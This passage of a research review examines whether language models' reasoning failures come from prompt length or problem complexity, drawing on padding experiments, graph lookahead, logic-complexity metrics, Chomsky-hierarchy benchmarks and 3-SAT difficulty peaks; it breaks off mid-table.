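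Part of such an interaction can come from how accuracy is measured. If a model solves a problem 98% of the time, a small disturbance will rarely change its answer. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, discuss this in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If extra text lowers the log-odds of every problem by 0.5, an accuracy of 98% falls to about 97%, one of 50% falls to 38%, and one of 5% falls to 3%. Problems of medium difficulty would then lose the most points even though the text affected all problems equally in log-odds.

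If added text shifted the log-odds of a correct answer equally for every question, a fixed penalty in log-odds would work, but one in percentage points would not. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested this on GPT-5.4, using 1,690 benchmark questions with and without meaningless text in front. Questions that the model answered inconsistently without the text also tended to change more when it was added, with a correlation of 0.21 even in log-odds. When the researchers simulated an equal shift for every question, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. The effect of the text therefore varied between questions in a way that no single penalty on either scale could remove.

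### What newer models and other fillers show

Average losses are smaller for some newer models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.5's reasoning traces on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, averaged 516 tokens with the added words and 522 without them. Those of gpt-oss-120b shrank by 20%, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

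These results are consistent with the larger losses on olympiad problems. The filler was less than a sixth as long, and GPT-5.5 used only about 500 tokens of reasoning per question, while the models in *Reasoning Shift* mostly used more than 20,000 per olympiad problem. If filler mainly lowers accuracy on problems that are hard for the model, we shouldn't expect to see the effect on MMLU-Pro.

Accuracy on individual questions also changed, even though the averages stayed stable. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the most affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell by an average of 26 points, after a correction for ordinary variation between runs, while its accuracy on other questions rose. The affected questions differed between models, and the correlation between the models' changes averaged 0.00. Even 10 tokens of made-up words changed some answers. Small padding effects should therefore be interpreted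 carefully, because they may partly come from changing the prompt at all rather than from making it longer.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of prompt length from the effects of the problem's position and the filler's content. It placed GSM8K problems at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of filler, with 50 problems in each condition. When the problem came after 64,000 tokens of worked solutions to other problems, all nine models solved at least 90%. When the problem was in the middle of the same material, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8%. When the filler was encyclopedia and news articles, the same model did slightly better with the problem in the middle than at the end. Prompt length was the same in all these cases, so it can't explain the drop.

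Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy when the problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, these models and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 16 to 56 points lower with the problem in the middle than at the end, depending on the model and length, probably because they solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the intended problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. Filler made of similar problems therefore changes the task, because the model must also work out which problem to solve.

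*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the harm from irrelevant sentences to specific attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another, in five small open models. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the models' support for "Berlin". The paper identified about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, whose contribution to the right answer weakened as they attended to the irrelevant words. Blocking these heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. The added passages in the main analysis had only about 12 or 100 tokens, so this mechanism concerns distraction and may have little to do with the distance effect that remained after masking.

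The most recent length test uses far longer prompts. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about networks described in long texts, compared prompts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash's fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, although Gemini's 11-point drop would matter if it were real. The comparison starts at 200,000 tokens, so it can't show how much accuracy the models had already lost before then. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

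### What padding cannot show

Padding a problem measures the effect of text that the model should ignore. In most reasoning benchmarks, the extra text in a longer problem contains conditions that the solver must use. These conditions may have a different effect, either making the problem harder or helping the solver rule out wrong answers early.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov and colleagues also put two unrelated olympiad problems into one prompt and asked the model to solve both. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 67.0% on them, compared with 82.8% when each problem stood alone and 80.3% when a problem followed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The second problem added far fewer tokens than the plays but lowered accuracy more, so the number of added tokens is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adding text the model must use, because the second problem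 also required a longer answer and more reasoning steps.

In a further test, Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with lemmas (small proved results) from olympiad mathematics, together with their proofs, and accuracy barely changed. gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% with the lemmas and 64.0% with the plays, and Qwen3.5-27B also scored about the same with both. But the researchers had not chosen lemmas that would help with the particular problems, and they note that testing directly useful text would need a different experiment.

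Padding can still give a rough idea of how much length alone contributes to the correlations in ordinary benchmarks. Cabrera and colleagues found that the failure rate rose by about 8 percentage points for each doubling of a problem's word count. One of their five models, gpt-oss-120b, lost 9.8 points on IMOAnswerBench when 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare preceded the problem. If a typical problem there has about 100 tokens, the added text doubled the prompt's length more than nine times, and accuracy fell by about one point per doubling. This estimate assumes that every doubling lowers accuracy by the same amount and that filler affects accuracy as the problem's own words do, and the second assumption is doubtful. But the estimate suggests that most of the 8 points come from what the extra words require the solver to do.

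A better comparison would add relevant or irrelevant text of the same length to the same problem. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses materials that allow this. It takes grade-school word problems and a harder version, GSM-P1, which adds to each problem a clause that matters for the answer. A third version instead adds a clause of matching length that has no digits and doesn't affect the calculation. Comparing this third version with the original problems shows the effect of a few irrelevant words, and comparing it with GSM-P1 shows the effect of having to use the added clause.

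## Can complexity be computed from a problem's logical structure?

Researchers can compute complexity from structure for some kinds of problems, but each published measure covers only part of what makes a problem hard. In the main tests of these measures, problems with higher scores were also longer. To change complexity while keeping length the same, the reverse of a padding experiment, researchers need a measure of complexity that isn't based on the amount of text or how often models fail. They have tried basing it on the amount of search a problem requires, the logical operators in its premises, and the kind of machine that could solve it.

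### Counting how far a solver must look ahead

The search measure applies to problems about graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and in a directed graph each edge runs one way. The solver gets a list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and must find a path from the start to the goal. Many simple proofs have the same form. If each node stands for a property, the edge from "cat" to "mammal" is the rule "if something is a cat, it is a mammal", and a path from one property to another proves that the first implies the second.

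*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) measured the difficulty of such problems by their lookahead. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines lookahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the correct next step. Breadth-first search extends every branch by one edge per round, so round 1 reaches every node one edge from the start and round 2 reaches every node two edges away. The search stops when it reaches the goal, or when every branch still growing began with the same first step.

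Rameshkumar and colleagues give an example with five edges: 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3. The solver must get from node 5 to node 6. Round 1 reaches nodes 3 and 4, the two possible first steps. Neither is the goal and both branches can still be extended, so the solver can't choose yet. Round 2 reaches 6 through 3, and 1 through 4. Since 6 is the goal, the correct first step is 3, and the lookahead is 2. The edge 2→3 makes no difference because no path from 5 leads to node 2. Adding a thousand more edges that start at unreachable nodes would make the prompt much longer, but the lookahead would still be 2.

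Lookahead also differs from the length of the path. Suppose we add the edges 6→7, 7→8 and 8→9 and make 9 the goal. The path now has five edges, but the lookahead is 3, because by round 3 the branch through 4 has ended, leaving only the branch through 3. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), which reuses these problems for training, makes the same distinction.

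Lookahead and distance differ most in a chain, where each node leads only to the next. Only one edge leaves the start, so round 1 determines the first step, and the lookahead is 1 whether the chain has two edges or 1,500. Rameshkumar and colleagues prefer lookahead to distance because a solver that takes the only available step has not searched.

Lookahead also relates to how language models work. They are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers that had learned graph search keep, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets and can thereby double the distance covered. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which every layer beyond the second doubles the distance the network can check before each move. Ten doublings cover 1,024 edges, and large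 models have dozens of layers. A shortage of layers is therefore unlikely to explain failures at a lookahead of a few hundred, although a network that could search that far may not learn to do so in training.

### Large graphs with little to search

Some graph tests look harder than they are. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark NLGraph, which includes questions about whether two nodes are connected. Its hard questions use random graphs with 26 to 35 nodes, where each possible edge exists with a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. The smallest, sparsest graphs average about 98 edges, and the largest, densest ones about 417.

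Rameshkumar and colleagues worked out how much search these graphs can require. When a path exists, the lookahead can't be greater than the length of the shortest one, because the search stops at the goal. In a random graph with N nodes and edge probability p, the average length of the shortest path is approximately

(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. With N = 26 and p = 0.3, this gives (3.258 − 0.577) / 2.054 + 0.5 ≈ 1.805. The expected lookahead is therefore at most about 1.8.

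That is the highest value for any graph in the hard set. With 35 nodes and p = 0.7, the same formula gives 1.43. The edge list is more than four times as long, but the search is shorter because the extra edges create shortcuts.

In 2023, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered 63% to 83% of NLGraph's hard connectivity questions correctly, depending on how Wang and colleagues prompted it. In 2025, Rameshkumar and colleagues reported 99% for o3-mini and 96% for DeepSeek-R1, even though they required a full path instead of a yes or no answer. The improvement is large, but it shows only that the newer models can handle long edge lists when the search is short.

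### What happened at larger lookahead

To test deeper search, Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD). Given a lookahead L and a number of branches B, the generator makes one correct path of L edges and B − 1 wrong branches of about the same length, all from the same start node. It then adds more nodes, undoing any addition that would change the lookahead. L ranged from 2 to 800, and B was 2, 4, 8 or 16, with ten graphs for each combination.

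They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and reached zero, at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200 and sooner when there were more branches. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped at larger lookaheads than that of the other two. The full o3 model, which they could afford to run only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none of those with more.

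The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, and they seemed to write fewer tokens as the lookahead grew. For these graphs, this answers critics' objection to earlier puzzle tests that the models had run out of space. But deeper search may not have caused the apparent drop in tokens, because the DeepRD prompts also grew enormously, and Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models write shorter traces when the same problem follows a lot of irrelevant text.

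The generator needs more than B × L nodes to build a graph with B branches and a lookahead of L. A graph with two branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least 201 nodes, and one with 16 branches and a lookahead of 800 has at least 12,801. The required answer also gets longer, because the model must write out the whole correct path, which has L edges. So a benchmark designed to measure complexity has the same confounder as the puzzles it was meant to improve on, because increasing the lookahead also increases prompt length, output length and the number of required steps.

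A second version of the test rules out long answers as the reason for a failure. Rameshkumar and colleagues rewrote the graphs as rules about made-up properties, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and asked only for the next step of the proof, so the answer is one word at any lookahead. The accuracy of R1 and o3 still began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64, smaller than with edge lists. It settled near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, which is what guessing would give.

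The earlier collapse suggests that lookahead does not fully measure difficulty. Turning a graph into sentences leaves its lookahead unchanged, so if lookahead alone determined difficulty, models should fail at about the same point on both versions. Prompt length may be one reason for the difference, since the sentences are much longer than pairs of numbers. The made-up words and the eight ways of phrasing a rule may also have contributed.

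These models are now old. In *GraphNIAH*, GPT-5.6-Luna at low reasoning effort correctly answered 66% of the questions that involved counting reachable nodes at a question depth of 100, 57% and 60% at the two intermediate depths, and 54% at a depth of 250. Its accuracy showed no sign of collapsing to zero in this range, although the figures are not directly comparable with the older models' results because the tasks differ and question depth isn't the same as lookahead.

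### What the chain tests imply

Chains separate lookahead from the other quantities, because their lookahead is always 1. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested chains with depths from 2 to 1,536, listing the edges in shuffled order. The models did much better than on graphs with two branches, but accuracy still dropped quickly once the chains were long enough, which lookahead can't explain.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues had already found that text-davinci-003 did worse on chains. Given a few worked examples, it answered 83% of general connectivity questions correctly but only 45% of questions about the two ends of a chain. The researchers suspected that the model was judging connection by how often the prompt mentioned each node, and each end of a chain appears only once.

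Rameshkumar and colleagues then listed the edges of each chain in the order of the path, and all the models performed almost perfectly. They report this in one sentence without figures, but it may be the most informative result in the paper. The ordered and original versions have the same prompt length, output length, number of required steps and lookahead, so none of these can be enough to make a model fail.

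The next edge is harder to find in a mixed-up list than in an ordered one. At every step, the model must look through the whole mixed-up list for the edge that begins where the last one ended. In an ordered list, that edge always comes next in the text, so the model can almost copy out the answer.

R1's traces also support this. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, all on graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked an edge it needed. In five it had missed one of the edges leaving the start, and in two it had made up an edge. After overlooking the edge, R1 usually searched the wrong branch correctly. In another 20 traces, where R1 gave a wrong path, the most common errors were made-up edges (16 cases) and overlooked edges (13).

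Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability, not token limits, constrains the models. The claim about token limits is well supported, but the claim about reasoning depends on whether finding an edge in a long, disordered list counts as reasoning. Failing to find one looks more like the failures in padding experiments, where a model doesn't use a relevant fact in its prompt. If so, prompt length may matter after all, because one edge is harder to find among 1,500 than among 15. The ordered chains show only that a long prompt does no harm when the model doesn't have to search it.

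A better test would vary the lookahead while keeping the number of edges the same. Saparov and colleagues did this with small transformers they trained themselves, using inputs of 128 tokens and graphs with at most 41 nodes. A model that saw every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often in training was almost perfect at all of them. A model trained on ordinary random graphs, where the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training included some such graphs.

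At a fixed input size, then, a model with the right training could handle large lookaheads. But fewer training runs succeeded as the maximum graph size rose, and larger models did no better. The decline can't be attributed to size alone, because larger graphs also allowed larger lookaheads in training. Networks this small may also be a poor guide to language models. But the fixed-size part of the experiment would be easy to repeat with DeepRD, by adding edges among unreachable nodes until every prompt has the same number of edges.

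Lookahead is also hard to apply outside graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues computed it for several large real-world networks and found that most pairs of nodes have a low lookahead. In one network of facts from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. But for NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, they used the number of lines in a proof instead, so their measure of complexity was again a measure of length. At most points in a real proof there are infinitely many valid next steps, so no search can go through them round by round.

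### Scoring the logic of the premises

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, proposed a measure for a wider range of logic problems. Their Logical Complexity Metric (LoCM) takes a problem written in first-order logic, a standard notation for statements about objects and their properties, and counts its operators:

LoCM = √( Σ ω(o) × n(o) + 2h )

Here n(o) is the number of times operator o occurs, ω(o) is its weight, and h is the number of inference hops, or steps in the reasoning that leads to the answer.

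| Operator | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ∧, ∨ | and, or | 1 |
| ∀, ∃ | every, some | 2 |
| ¬ | not | 2 |
| →, ↔ | if, if and only if | 3 |
| ⊕ | one or the other, but not both | 3.5 |

Suppose a problem has three premises: Ada is a poet, every poet is either shy or loud but not both, and Ada is not loud. The question is whether Ada is shy. In logical notation, the second premise is ∀x (Poet(x) → (Shy(x) ⊕ Loud(x))), and the third is ¬Loud(Ada). The operators contribute 2 + 3 + 3.5 + 2 = 10.5. The answer takes two hops, first that Ada is either shy or loud, and then that she is shy because she isn't loud. The hops add 4, for a total of 14.5, and the score is √14.5 ≈ 3.8.

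An easier problem can have the same number of premises, as in this example: "Ada is a poet. Every poet is shy. Ada is loud. Is Ada shy?" This problem has one ∀, one → and one hop, so its score is √7 ≈ 2.6. The scores seem to rank the two problems correctly.

But LoCM depends on wording. "Shy or loud, but not both" can also be written as the equivalent formula (Shy ∨ Loud) ∧ ¬(Shy ∧ Loud), which has a weight of 5 instead of 3.5 and raises the first problem's score from 3.8 to 4.0. Adding two irrelevant rules, such as "If Ben is a baker, Ben is tired", adds 6 to the total and raises the score from 3.8 to 4.5, although the question about Ada hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues checked that renaming variables and moving brackets don't change the score, which is a much weaker requirement than independence from wording.

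They scored a set of generated logic problems, each with the answer true, false or uncertain, and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-4.1 Mini, DeepSeek V3.1 and several sizes of Qwen and Gemma. Accuracy fell as the problems' scores rose. GPT-4.1 Mini correctly answered 95% of the problems in the lowest-scoring group and 44% in the highest-scoring group, compared with 33% for guessing.

The paper compares these declines to water freezing, which overstates how sudden some of them were. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy never fell by more than 13 points between neighboring groups. The comparison fits Qwen3-14B better, since its accuracy fell from 70% to 46% from one group to the next.

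### Does the score predict failure at equal length?

Problems with higher scores usually have more premises, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a stratified test, comparing problems whose premise counts fell within the same narrow range.

| Number of premises | LoCM score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5.2 | 1.4–2.4 | 96.77% |
| 1 to 5.2 | 2.4–3.4 | 95.30% |
| 1 to 5.2 | 3.4–4.4 | 93.08% |
| 1 to 5.2 | 4.4–5.4 | 85.39% |
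| 13.6 to 17.8 | 5.1–6.3 | 77.78% |
| 13.6 to 17.8 | 6.3–7.4 | 66.67% |
| 13.6 to 17.8 | 7.4–8.5 | 61.67% |
| 13.6 to 17.8 | 8.5–9.7 | 49.57% |

As complexity increased, accuracy fell by 11 points in the range with few premises and by 28 points in the range with many. The difference between these drops comes mostly from measuring accuracy in percentage points. In log-odds, the drops are 1.6 and 1.3, so complexity has no larger effect in the longer problems.

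The fall within each range is evidence that structure matters beyond the number of premises. This evidence would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had named the model and given the number of problems in each group. The range from 1 to 5.2 is also not very narrow, since one problem in it can have five times as many premises as another. The range from 13.6 to 17.8 allows only 14 to 17 premises, so it controls for length much better.

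The test holds premise count roughly fixed but lets token count vary, and tokens are what models process. "Every poet is shy" and "Every poet is either shy or loud, but not both" are one premise each, but the second has ten words instead of four. It also has the higher score, because it has more operators. An extra operator nearly always needs extra words, and it adds tokens twice because the prompts include each premise in logical notation as well as in English. Within a range of premise counts, the problems with higher scores therefore almost certainly had longer prompts.

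The table gives another hint that the score already includes some of the effect of length. The highest-scoring short problems and the lowest-scoring long ones have similar scores, with midpoints of about 4.9 and 5.7, and their accuracies differ by 7.6 points. Among the long problems, accuracy falls by about 8 points for each point of score, so the difference in score alone would predict a gap of 6 or 7 points. Having around three times as many premises seems to lower accuracy hardly any further. Either premises hardly matter, or the score already accounts for them by counting the operators in each one.

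The choice of weights raises another problem. Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations on a separate set of problems and used the correlation between the score and model accuracy to select the weights. They also chose the square root because it gave a stronger correlation than the alternatives. A measure built this way will tend to show accuracy falling as complexity rises, whatever the reason for the failures. If models fail because premises are long, the search will favor weights that give higher scores to problems with long premises. The measure can still help predict failures, but it is weaker evidence about their cause.

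The tuning also gained very little over counting hops. Before the square root was taken, the weighted formula with the full set of operators and hops had a correlation of −0.391 with accuracy, compared with −0.370 for the number of hops alone. An obvious comparison, with the number of tokens in the prompt, is missing.

### Ranking problems by the memory they need

Theoretical computer science offers a measure of complexity that nobody has tuned on language models. A formal language is a set of strings that obey some rule, such as all strings with an even number of 1s (the parity task). The Chomsky hierarchy sorts these languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. A regular language, such as parity, needs only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language, such as any number of a's followed by equally many b's, needs a stack, a pile from which the machine can remove only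 the top item. Adding equally many c's makes the language context-sensitive, which requires memory proportional to the length of the input. Recursively enumerable languages can need unlimited memory.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChomskyBench, a benchmark based on this ranking. It has 115 tasks, with 15 to 29 in each class, and splits the context-free class in two according to whether the machine ever has a choice of moves. The table covers five of the twelve models tested and shows the percentage of tasks each got completely right.

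| Model | Regular | Context-free, no choices | Context-free, with choices | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 10 |

Dong and colleagues describe a "sharp, monotonic decrease" in performance from the simplest class to the most complex. Of these five models, only Qwen3-235B fits that description. GPT-5 did worst on the simpler kind of context-free task, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular languages, the easiest class in theory. Each class has so few tasks that a single one changes the score by about three to seven points, so some of the irregularity is probably due to chance. But DeepSeek's pattern became more pronounced when it had 32 attempts at each task. It solved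 14% of the regular tasks at least once, compared with 44% of the context-sensitive ones and 65% of the context-free ones with choices.

A class describes a whole language, so, like NP-hardness, it gives little information about a single case, and a test question usually concerns just one string. In the paper's example task, the model must simulate a machine on the string "abba" and report the number of steps, the final state and the marks left on the tape. The machine is of the context-sensitive kind, but it recognizes even-length palindromes, a language that is only context-free. In two cases, the printed rules also give two different moves for the same state and letter, so a model could fail because the instructions are ambiguous.

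Dong and colleagues recognize that tasks in the higher classes often need longer strings. They say they used "overlapping length distributions" in all the classes, and that accuracy fell more steeply between classes than with length within a class, but they show no table for this analysis. Typical lengths can also differ between classes even when the distributions overlap. If regular tasks had strings of 4 to 20 letters and context-sensitive tasks had strings of 10 to 40, the distributions would overlap, but the typical context-sensitive string would be about twice as long.

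Matching the strings' lengths wouldn't be enough either, because the prompt must also describe the machine. In the "abba" example, the model gets a four-letter string and 16 rules for processing it. Machines with more kinds of memory tend to need more rules, so prompts can get longer from one class to the next even when the strings don't. Satisfiability problems allow a cleaner comparison, because their difficulty can rise and then fall while the text keeps getting longer.

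## What do logic puzzles with a known peak of difficulty show?

In the logic puzzles called 3-SAT, adding conditions first makes the typical puzzle harder for a computer program to solve, then easier. A language model's accuracy should keep falling as conditions are added if length alone lowers it, but should recover once the puzzles get easier if difficulty lowers it. Experiments have found both patterns, and some of the recovery may come from guessing.

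### How difficulty peaks in 3-SAT

A 3-SAT puzzle, or formula, is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause has three parts, and at least one of them must hold. This formula has three clauses:

- A or B or C
- not A or not B or not C
- A or not B or C

Making all three variables true breaks the second clause, and making them all false breaks the first. Making A true and the others false satisfies every clause. There are eight ways to assign values to A, B and C, and each clause rules out exactly one, which leaves five solutions. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one solution and unsatisfiable if it has none.

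With more variables, each clause still rules out an eighth of all assignments, though different clauses often rule out the same ones. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives the average number of solutions for random formulas. With n variables and m clauses of three parts, it is

2^n × (7/8)^m

The ratio of clauses to variables, m/n, largely determines how hard a random formula is. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* that large random formulas are almost all satisfiable below a ratio of about 4.267 and almost all unsatisfiable above it. Classical programs for these puzzles, called SAT solvers, choose a value for one variable, work out what follows, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Far below the threshold, there are so many solutions that few choices go wrong. Far above it, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the solver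 can rule out whole groups of assignments at once. Near the threshold, solutions are rare and contradictions appear late, so the solver has to search the most.

The table shows what this means for 10 variables, which have 1,024 possible assignments.

| Clauses | Ratio | Average number of solutions | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 71 | Satisfiable, with many solutions |
| 43 | 4.3 | 3.3 | Could be either, and needs the most search |
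| 80 | 8.0 | 0.02 | Unsatisfiable, with early contradictions |

The prompt grows about fourfold from the first row to the last, while hardness rises and then falls. Output length hardly changes because the answer is either ten values or a statement that no solution exists.

The peak is less clear in small formulas. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, note that with few variables the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is gradual, and that its midpoint shifts by an amount that depends on how researchers generate the formulas and locate the midpoint. With 10 variables, the average number of solutions falls to one only at about 52 clauses, or 5.2 clauses per variable, so 43 clauses marks the peak only roughly. Even the hardest formulas of this size are easy in absolute terms, because a computer can check all 1,024 assignments almost instantly.

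### An easy-hard-easy curve

Hazra and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and four models without reasoning training: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The formulas had up to 10 variables and 110 clauses, with clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11. In the main version, each variable became a dish and each clause a diner, who is satisfied if the group orders a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model had to list the dishes to order and the dishes to leave out, or return two empty lists if no choice satisfied everyone.

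The four models without reasoning training did well at low ratios, fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard region, and did better again at high ratios. Prompt length alone can't explain this pattern, because the models did better on the longest prompts than on medium-length ones. R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy regions.

The researchers then looked only at satisfiable formulas and compared accuracy with the share of assignments that are solutions. For the models other than R1, accuracy rose with this share, both inside and outside the hard region. Some of this rise could come from guessing an assignment and then repairing a few broken clauses, which works much better when solutions are common. With 10 variables, a random assignment solves 26% of formulas with 10 clauses but only 0.3% of those with 43.

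R1's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the share, which Hazra and colleagues compare to the behavior of a classical solver. R1's traces also contained backtracking and standard solver shortcuts, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to search to some extent. It still made mistakes, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses, which is similar to overlooking edges in the graph tests.

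Results on 2-SAT, an easier puzzle in which each clause has two parts, make the hard region more difficult to interpret. The models other than R1 also did worse near the 2-SAT threshold, which is at a ratio of 1, even though a fast method can solve any 2-SAT formula. Something besides the amount of search required must therefore contribute to the dip.

### How guessing could produce the same curve

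Hazra and colleagues define the hard region as the ratios of clauses to variables at which some random formulas are satisfiable and others are not. This is also the region where a model can't guess the answer from the formula's length. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) describes the same shortcut for puzzles written as ordinary sentences, where the number of conditions relative to the number of terms often indicates the answer.

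For a task in which a model only has to say whether a formula is satisfiable, the table gives the accuracy of three strategies that involve no reasoning.

| | Low ratio: all satisfiable | Threshold: half satisfiable | High ratio: none satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer "unsatisfiable" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Answer "satisfiable" if the formula is short and "unsatisfiable" if it is long | 100% | 50% | 100% |

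The third strategy produces an easy-hard-easy curve without solving anything. In the menu task, a model must give a working order to be correct on a satisfiable formula. But a model that returns empty lists for long formulas will be correct above the threshold. A bias towards "unsatisfiable" would raise the right side of the curve and lower accuracy on satisfiable formulas elsewhere. If the bias affected only long formulas, the left side would stay high.

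Hazra and colleagues suspect that some models treat length as a sign of unsatisfiability. In one example, a model wrote that the formula was too large to solve by hand and returned an empty answer. However, when the researchers asked only whether formulas were satisfiable, every model except R1 had trouble recognizing the unsatisfiable ones. A general bias towards answering "unsatisfiable" is therefore unlikely, although a bias limited to the longest formulas is possible.

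Zhang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with 12 models and formulas of 75 variables, generating 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models leaned strongly towards answering "satisfiable". Their accuracy was close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards, where almost every formula is unsatisfiable. Only GPT-5 and o1 did much better than the rest. The other models gave much the same answer throughout, but someone who saw only their accuracy curve might conclude that longer prompts had caused the decline.

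Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs of formulas to remove the clue that length provides. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable with one small edit, which reversed one part of a clause, replaced a variable, or deleted a clause. The two formulas have almost the same length and ratio, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" judges 50% of the formulas correctly but gets no pairs right, and random guessing gets 25% of pairs right.

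With 5 or 10 variables, the models judged most pairs correctly. By 25 variables, those without reasoning training typically scored below 20%, worse than guessing, because their answers were so one-sided. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about a fifth of its runs at 50 finished. The pairing removes length as a clue to the verdict, but it can't separate the effects of length and difficulty on the decline from 25 to 50 variables, because the prompts roughly double in length as the search gets harder.

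Other satisfiability tests have the same problem with one-sided answers. *SATBench* (2025) reports average accuracies of 67.3% on its hard satisfiable puzzles and 39.3% on its hard unsatisfiable ones. It suggests that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because the solver must rule out every assignment. But the two figures average 53.3%, which is close to chance, so models that mostly guessed, and guessed "satisfiable" more often, would produce nearly the same result.

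A model can guess that a formula is satisfiable, and asking for a solution exposes such guesses. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave models satisfiable 2-SAT formulas with 200 clauses in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. Llama-3.3-70B called 98.3% of them satisfiable but never gave a valid assignment. On a comparable set with 100 clauses, gpt-oss-120b judged every formula correctly but gave valid assignments for only 53.3%.

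### Does the number of solutions predict difficulty?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, doubt that solver thresholds suit language models at all. They argue that a sharp peak depends on the shortcuts that solvers use and would hardly appear in a model that works by trial and checking. For a puzzle with v variables and c clauses of w parts each, they estimate difficulty as

D = log₂ v + 2 log₂ c − w + v/w

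For 3-SAT with 10 variables, D is 12.3 at 20 clauses, 14.5 at 43 and 16.3 at 80. When v and w are fixed, D always rises with the number of clauses, so it predicts no peak and can't separate complexity from length. This does not directly contradict the easy-hard-easy curve, because every *SATURN* puzzle has a solution and a model therefore can't gain accuracy by giving up.

The researchers compared D with how often four small models solved a puzzle at least once in three tries. D explained 50% to 75% of the variation between difficulty levels, depending on the model. They present D as an estimate based on the size of the solution space, but their derivation replaces the number of solutions with 2^w, which doesn't depend on the number of clauses. They also tried a formula equivalent to the average number of solutions in random puzzles, which explained only 29% of the variation on average.

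The share of assignments that solve a puzzle may be a more useful measure than the number of solutions. With c random clauses of w literals each, that share is about (1 − 1/2^w)^c. The published results include puzzles of different lengths with nearly equal shares. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, solved these puzzles at least once in three tries.

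| Share of assignments left | 20 clauses | 40 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | – | 7% (3 parts per clause) |
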